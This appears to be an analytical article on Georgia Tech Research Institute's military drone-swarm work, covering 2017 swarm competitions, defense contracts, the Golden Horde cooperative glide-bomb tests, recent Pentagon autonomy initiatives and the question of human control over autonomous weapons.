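The Naval Academy won both its matches and the tournament. Its match against Army is the most relevant to how much numbers matter, because the smaller team won easily. Quadcopters scored only one of the 24 hits on aircraft, so Navy's 11 fixed-wing aircraft must have scored at least 15 hits and Army's 17 at most eight. That is nearly three times as many hits per aircraft for Navy. Something other than numbers made the difference, perhaps tactics or a faster launch, but one match isn't enough to tell which.

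Army took an early lead in the first match, but DARPA said Air Force won because it could get a larger swarm into the air quickly. Davis also said that the team that got airborne first had an advantage, so the scores partly reflect the ground crews' performance.

Michael Day, who led GTRI's support work with Warren Lee, told Georgia Tech that a crew could spend no more than about 30 seconds on each aircraft. Even at that pace, one crew would need 15 minutes, or half a round, to launch 30 aircraft. Day also said that flying 30 aircraft was much more stressful than flying five or ten because there were so many more tasks to manage. Before the tournament, none of the student teams had flown more than four aircraft at once.

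The final had 60 aircraft in the air, with 50 competing and the rest circling in reserve. This pushed the experimental network to its limits, and both teams found it harder to send commands and update their tactics. After the February contest, Jones had said there was no significant technical difference between flying swarms of ten and flying 50 against 50. DARPA had built a different network for the tournament, but that network's trouble with 60 aircraft suggests Jones was too optimistic about flying 100.

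The aircraft could choose their own maneuvers, but the teams still relied on students to adjust tactics from the ground during the match. A swarm that loses contact with its commanders may keep fighting, but only with the tactics it had when the link failed.

### Simple rules in the air

Some of the tournament aircraft used the greedy tactic, which GTRI calls Greedy Shooter. DeMarco said the tactic had a 50% success rate in SCRIMMAGE. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent, since two identical teams would also each win about half their fights.

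Pippin had written an alternative in which the aircraft have no fixed leader and negotiate over who takes which target. GTRI was also studying wingman-style pairs like those Strickland later tested. DeMarco hoped that a solution to two-against-two fights might extend to a whole swarm. Strickland's results gave this idea mixed support, since the trained networks handled large fights much better than the scripted pairs did.

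DeMarco also warned that a swarm of aircraft running simple algorithms can look more intelligent than it is. Aircraft turning toward the same opponent may seem to be coordinating an attack when each one is just following the greedy rule.

### Real flight, simulated combat

The two contests of 2017 were real tests of launching, flying and communicating, but their combat was largely simulated. The aircraft fired no real shots, so the chance of a hit depended on the referee's rules. Strickland's results depended heavily on the quality of the simulated weapons, and a different rule for hits at Camp Roberts could likewise have changed which tactics did well.

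The aircraft in both contests also had information about all their opponents, which made finding them much too easy. Onboard cameras or radars would miss some opponents and get the positions of others wrong. Two aircraft might then disagree about how many targets there were, and resolving that is harder than dividing up a shared list. GTRI was using SCRIMMAGE to find out how much information the aircraft needed for negotiating over targets to be worthwhile.

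The organizers do not describe any deliberate jamming, though Day said in February that GTRI and NPS were still working to get rid of radio noise on their networks. Jamming could cut off both commands from the ground and messages between aircraft, and the flights provide little evidence of how either team's software would have performed under it.

Bradley Knaus, a Navy physicist who worked on the tournament, told GCN (2017), a magazine about government technology, that swarm technologies were "sort of in an immature state". He wanted cheaper drones that could fly longer and carry more. Davis was more upbeat and said the biggest surprise was how well everything had worked. Their views are compatible, because keeping 60 small aircraft in the same airspace was an achievement in 2017, even though foam aircraft with hobby-grade parts were far from a military system.

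More flights would help with some of these gaps. But mapping a swarm's performance takes more runs than is usually feasible with real aircraft, as Clark and colleagues point out. A more practical use of flights is to check the simulator. Researchers could stage a few fights between real aircraft, recreate them in SCRIMMAGE with the same software and starting positions, and see whether the simulated aircraft behave the same way. The February experiment was well suited to this comparison because it used identical aircraft and tracked them in detail.

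As of late 2026, the April tournament is the latest swarm flight involving GTRI with an easily found public account. The main exception is the Air Force's test of glide bombs running GTRI's software, which is part of a weapons program. GTRI may well have flown other swarms since 2017, because military sponsors generally don't have to publicize their tests.

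## Contracts, weapon tests and the Defense Department's aims

Military sponsors kept paying for GTRI's swarm work after the flights of 2017. The Defense Department publishes a daily list of its larger contracts. Four awards to GTARC, the corporation that holds GTRI's contracts, are for swarms or for weapons that cooperate:

| Award and sponsor | Date | Maximum value | Committed at signing | Stated purpose |
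|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Cost UAS Swarm Technology, ONR | Fiscal 2019 | $17.4 million ($9.8 million without options) | $9.1 million | Prototyping, analysis and support for distributed autonomy |
| Golden Horde, Air Force | December 2019 | $85 million | $17.3 million | Research on new munition technologies, and weapon demonstrations |
| Heterogeneous Autonomy Prototyping Evolution, ONR | January 2022 | $35.2 million | $2 million | Swarms with mixed sensors, and "super swarm" systems |
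| Heterogeneous Autonomy Prototyping Execution, ONR | September 2024 | $84.7 million ($51.7 million without remaining options) | $6 million | Extending swarm autonomy from expendable UAVs to mixed sensors and super swarms |

The official notices survive mainly in reprints. The low-cost swarm figures come from AFCEA's *Georgia Tech Applied Research to Help ONR with Autonomy*, and those for Golden Horde come from gcacnews' *Contract* (2019). ClearanceJobs' *Defense contracts valued at $7 million and above* reprints the 2022 notice without a date, but a 36-month contract ending on January 12, 2025 would have begun on January 13, 2022. That date was a Thursday, and Martin's *Navy Taps Georgia Tech's Research Arm to Help Study Swarm Heterogeneity* gives Thursday as the day of the announcement. SAM Daily's *Heterogeneous Autonomy Prototyping Execution* (2024) dates the newest award to September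 12, 2024, and Defense Daily gives the value of its options and an end date of September 2027.

The four contracts have a combined maximum value of about $222 million, but the Defense Department committed about $34 million when it signed them. It probably committed more later, because long research contracts are usually funded in installments, though it never has to buy the options. The 2022 contract had 22 options, and ONR committed only 6% of that contract's maximum value at the start.

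The awards are also weak evidence of how GTRI compares with its rivals. ONR describes its three contracts as competitive, but GTARC won them under a standing invitation, open all year, for proposals on all kinds of naval research. ONR doesn't know how many proposals it received in response. The Air Force held no competition for Golden Horde, saying that only one source could meet its needs.

The sequence of ONR contracts suggests that ONR staff, who could see results that GTRI has not published, wanted more of the work. If ONR used its options on the low-cost swarm contract, that work ran until January 2022, the month the second contract began. The third contract started before the second was due to end, and each new contract had at least twice the ceiling of the one before.

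### Mixed sensors and super swarms

The low-cost swarm contract continued the theme of LOCUST, the ONR program for which GTRI launched 30 aircraft in May 2016. GTRI has no documented role in the program's earlier flights or in the ship launch that ONR planned for 2016. The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015) describes launches of Coyotes, which are small tube-launched drones, and a formation flight by nine aircraft, but does not mention GTRI.

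In the two later contracts, "heterogeneous" mainly means that members of the swarm carry different sensors. ONR expects this to make target detection more reliable. Suppose a camera and a radio receiver each give a false alarm one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same object only one time in a hundred. Two identical cameras would be less useful, since the same decoy could fool both. But requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more real targets. If each detects nine out of ten, both will detect only about eight.

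The 2022 contract also covers how GTRI's software could work with other autonomy software, so that a swarm might combine different kinds of aircraft, or aircraft with vehicles at sea or on land. Mixing vehicles makes tasks harder to assign because the members are no longer interchangeable. If only three of ten aircraft carry the sensor that a job needs, losing those three ends the job even if the other seven still work. A mixed swarm may therefore tolerate losses less well than a uniform one of the same size.

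The Office of Naval Research's *Advanced Autonomous Systems* defines the goal of a "super swarm" as mixed swarms, operating in several domains, that make an adversary's ability to counter them "either inadequate or irrelevant". The intended uses are long-range precision strike and surveillance of wide areas. The definition gives no number of drones, but the research topics include manufacturing for scale and cost, which bears indirectly on swarm size. Other topics are longer range, better sensing, and autonomy for places where navigation signals and communications fail. The program officer, Lee Mastroianni, also managed LOCUST.

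Neither notice has performance targets, and GTRI has published little about the results. The contracts show what ONR wanted GTRI to investigate, but they are not evidence that a working super swarm exists.

### Golden Horde: drone software in a glide bomb

Golden Horde, an Air Force program to make existing weapons communicate and cooperate, is much better documented in public sources. It is also the clearest case of GTRI reusing its UAV software. The first order under GTARC's contract was worth up to $46 million, and work began before the two sides had settled the final terms. Inside Defense reported a separate $100 million contract for one of the other major contractors, Scientific Applications Research Associates (SARA), which was working on how to fit the communications and autonomy equipment into existing munitions.

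The weapon was Boeing's Small Diameter Bomb, which glides to its target. Engineers replaced the laser seeker in its nose with a processor running GTRI's software, a radio from L3Harris and a seeker from SARA. F-16 fighters dropped the modified bombs in three tests, with two bombs in December 2020, four in February 2021 and six in May 2021.

In the first test, the two bombs communicated and agreed on targets, but both hit a preset failsafe location instead. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported afterwards that an improper software load had kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. Hardware-in-the-loop testing exists largely to catch problems of this kind, but it can't help if someone loads different software for the flight.

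The last test, on May 25, 2021, met all three of its new objectives, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). Six bombs and a ground station shared one radio network. The ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target during flight, and they jointly determined which of them should go to it. Two bombs also arrived at a single target at nearly the same time. GTRI's timing algorithm, which had coordinated arrivals at two separate targets in the second test, needed no software changes to do this.

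Arrival times were harder to predict and control for the gliding bombs than for powered drones. At a constant speed, arrival time is distance divided by speed, but for a glider the software needs a more detailed prediction. A powered drone that is running late can speed up, while a glider mostly has to adjust its path, and any detour uses up height that it can't regain. GTRI engineer Kyle Keppler, who led development of the algorithms, said gliding also limited how often the bombs could change their paths, so the group can't swap jobs as freely as powered drones can.

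Getting the software, radios and bombs to work together in a real drop was probably a harder achievement than choosing the best assignment, since six bombs and six targets can be paired in only 720 ways. The tests provide less evidence of how well the decentralized design copes with losses, because the accounts of the May test don't mention anyone deliberately disabling a bomb or a radio.

### Play calling

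GTRI calls its method play calling, after American football, in which a team rehearses a set of plays and a coach or player picks one for the moment. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* defines a play as a group behavior that switches on or off when predefined conditions hold. The plays for a mission make up its playbook, and the bombs do not invent tactics of their own.

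Before launch, planners also give the weapons rules of engagement, which set out what the weapons may and may not do and what should happen if they find no acceptable option. The failsafe location in the first test was a simple example.

The main advantage of a playbook is that engineers can test each play beforehand, and a planner can leave out any that seem unsuitable. It also reduces communication, since each weapon can use the play to predict roughly what the others will do. But a playbook covers only situations that someone expected, and an enemy that works out the conditions for a play might be able to trigger it on purpose. Testing the plays one by one may also miss problems that come from switching between them. In a mild example, Strickland's simulated aircraft switched tactics so often that they rarely finished a coordinated attack.

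### What became of the program

After the third test, the Air Force moved Golden Horde from dropping real bombs to the Colosseum, a series of simulated competitions. Sprague (2021), in *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program*, lists eight competitors, including GTRI, a team from the Air Force's own laboratory, and six companies, among them Lockheed Martin and Shield AI. The teams were to compete every quarter, and the winners were to fly their software on UAVs in 2022.

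GTRI's part in the program is documented only up to its selection. The Air Force's fact sheet mostly covers simulation tools and lists no winners, so it is unclear how GTRI performed or whether the 2022 flights took place.

Inside Defense had described Golden Horde as one of the projects meant to speed new technology into a program of record, a program with its own regular place in the budget. The move to simulation suggests that the Air Force was not ready to buy the modified bombs. The software did not necessarily fail, since the laboratory says the same technology could work in new weapons, UAVs and underwater vehicles. But the tests alone are not evidence that any military unit uses GTRI's software in combat.

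### From Replicator to a new command

While GTRI was working on these contracts, the Defense Department was trying to buy cheap autonomous vehicles in much larger numbers. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, which was supposed to field "multiple thousands" of them within two years. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) announced Replicator's second group of purchases, which included software to make the other systems more autonomous and resilient.

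Replicator fell well short of its goal. Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds of systems by the deadline, and the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official for a similar count. But T.S. Allen, who had directed the effort, said the goal was on track when he left a few months before the deadline (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Some of the disagreement may be about whether to count drones on order or only those delivered to troops. Hicks's stated goal was fielding, so the lower count seems the fairer test.

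The department, which also calls itself the Department of War, has reorganized the work several times since. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put that group under a single manager for unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the manager authority over small drones, swarming software and the related budgets. The change could eventually affect GTRI's ONR contracts, depending on which Navy programs the manager takes over.

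In September 2026 Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The department wants to establish it by October 1, 2027 and needs legislation to do so (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent later obtained a subsequent memo that sets January 7, 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

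The sums are now far larger than anything GTRI has received for swarms. Hegseth wants $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The combined ceiling of GTARC's four contracts is less than half a percent of that. The department also plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers in a September competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*), but these drones won't form a swarm if each one still needs a pilot.

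Two other efforts are closer to GTRI's specialty. The Air Force is looking for AI-controlled swarms that it can deploy quickly to protect its bases, according to Peck's *US Air Force seeks 'rapidly deployable' drone swarms for base security* (2026). The other effort is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one person direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. The department opened a $100 million prize challenge for it in January 2026 (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). On November 19, the department said it had advanced the program and would publish the results once the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

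GTRI does not appear in the June memo, in either announcement about the orchestrator or in Vincent's reports on the new command. Its experience is clearly relevant to the work they describe, but that does not show it has a role. GTRI's documented part in the department's swarm work is still its contracts with ONR and the Air Force.

### How much control people keep

GTRI's Pete Crump said the Golden Horde bombs could meet their objectives "without human involvement". The phrase fairly describes how the bombs divide up targets after release, but not the whole attack, because people choose the targets, the plays and the rules of engagement.

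The Air Force calls the bombs semi-autonomous for this reason. The term comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which it reissued in January 2023. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits both kinds but requires designs that let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons, except those in a few categories, before development and again before fielding.

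How much the weapon's software has to determine depends on how broadly a specific target group is defined. It has little to determine if the group is three vehicles that a planner has identified in photographs, but if the group is a whole type of vehicle anywhere in a large area, it has to determine which vehicles belong to the group and whether civilians are nearby. The May 2021 test is also somewhat at odds with the Air Force's explanation that a person selects targets during mission planning, because the bombs received the new target in flight. A person may well have chosen that target, but would have had much less time to check it.

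In a 2021 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms are future weapons of mass destruction, because they could cause mass harm and can't be controlled well enough to keep civilians safe. Cooperation could add to the danger, because if one drone mistakes a bus for a military truck and shares that information, the others may act on the same mistake.

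The department generally holds that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, as the US government argued at United Nations talks in 2018. More recently, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" when the orchestrator challenge opened. He said this person must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why.

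This is a reasonable answer for Golden Horde as the Air Force tested it, with six bombs and a fixed playbook. It is less convincing for a super swarm, because one person can't follow hundreds of vehicles closely enough to know why each is doing what it does. ONR promised in 2015 that a human would always monitor a LOCUST mission and be able to take control. That requires a working radio link, and ONR now wants swarms that can operate without one. When the link is down, people can control a swarm only through the limits they set before launch.

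The orchestrator could make those limits harder to check. Donovan wants operators to give orders in plain language rather than by "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". That would be quicker and easier to learn, but engineers cannot test every sentence an operator might say, as they can every play in a short playbook. A cautious design could have the software translate the order into a choice among tested plays and show that choice to the operator before anything moves.
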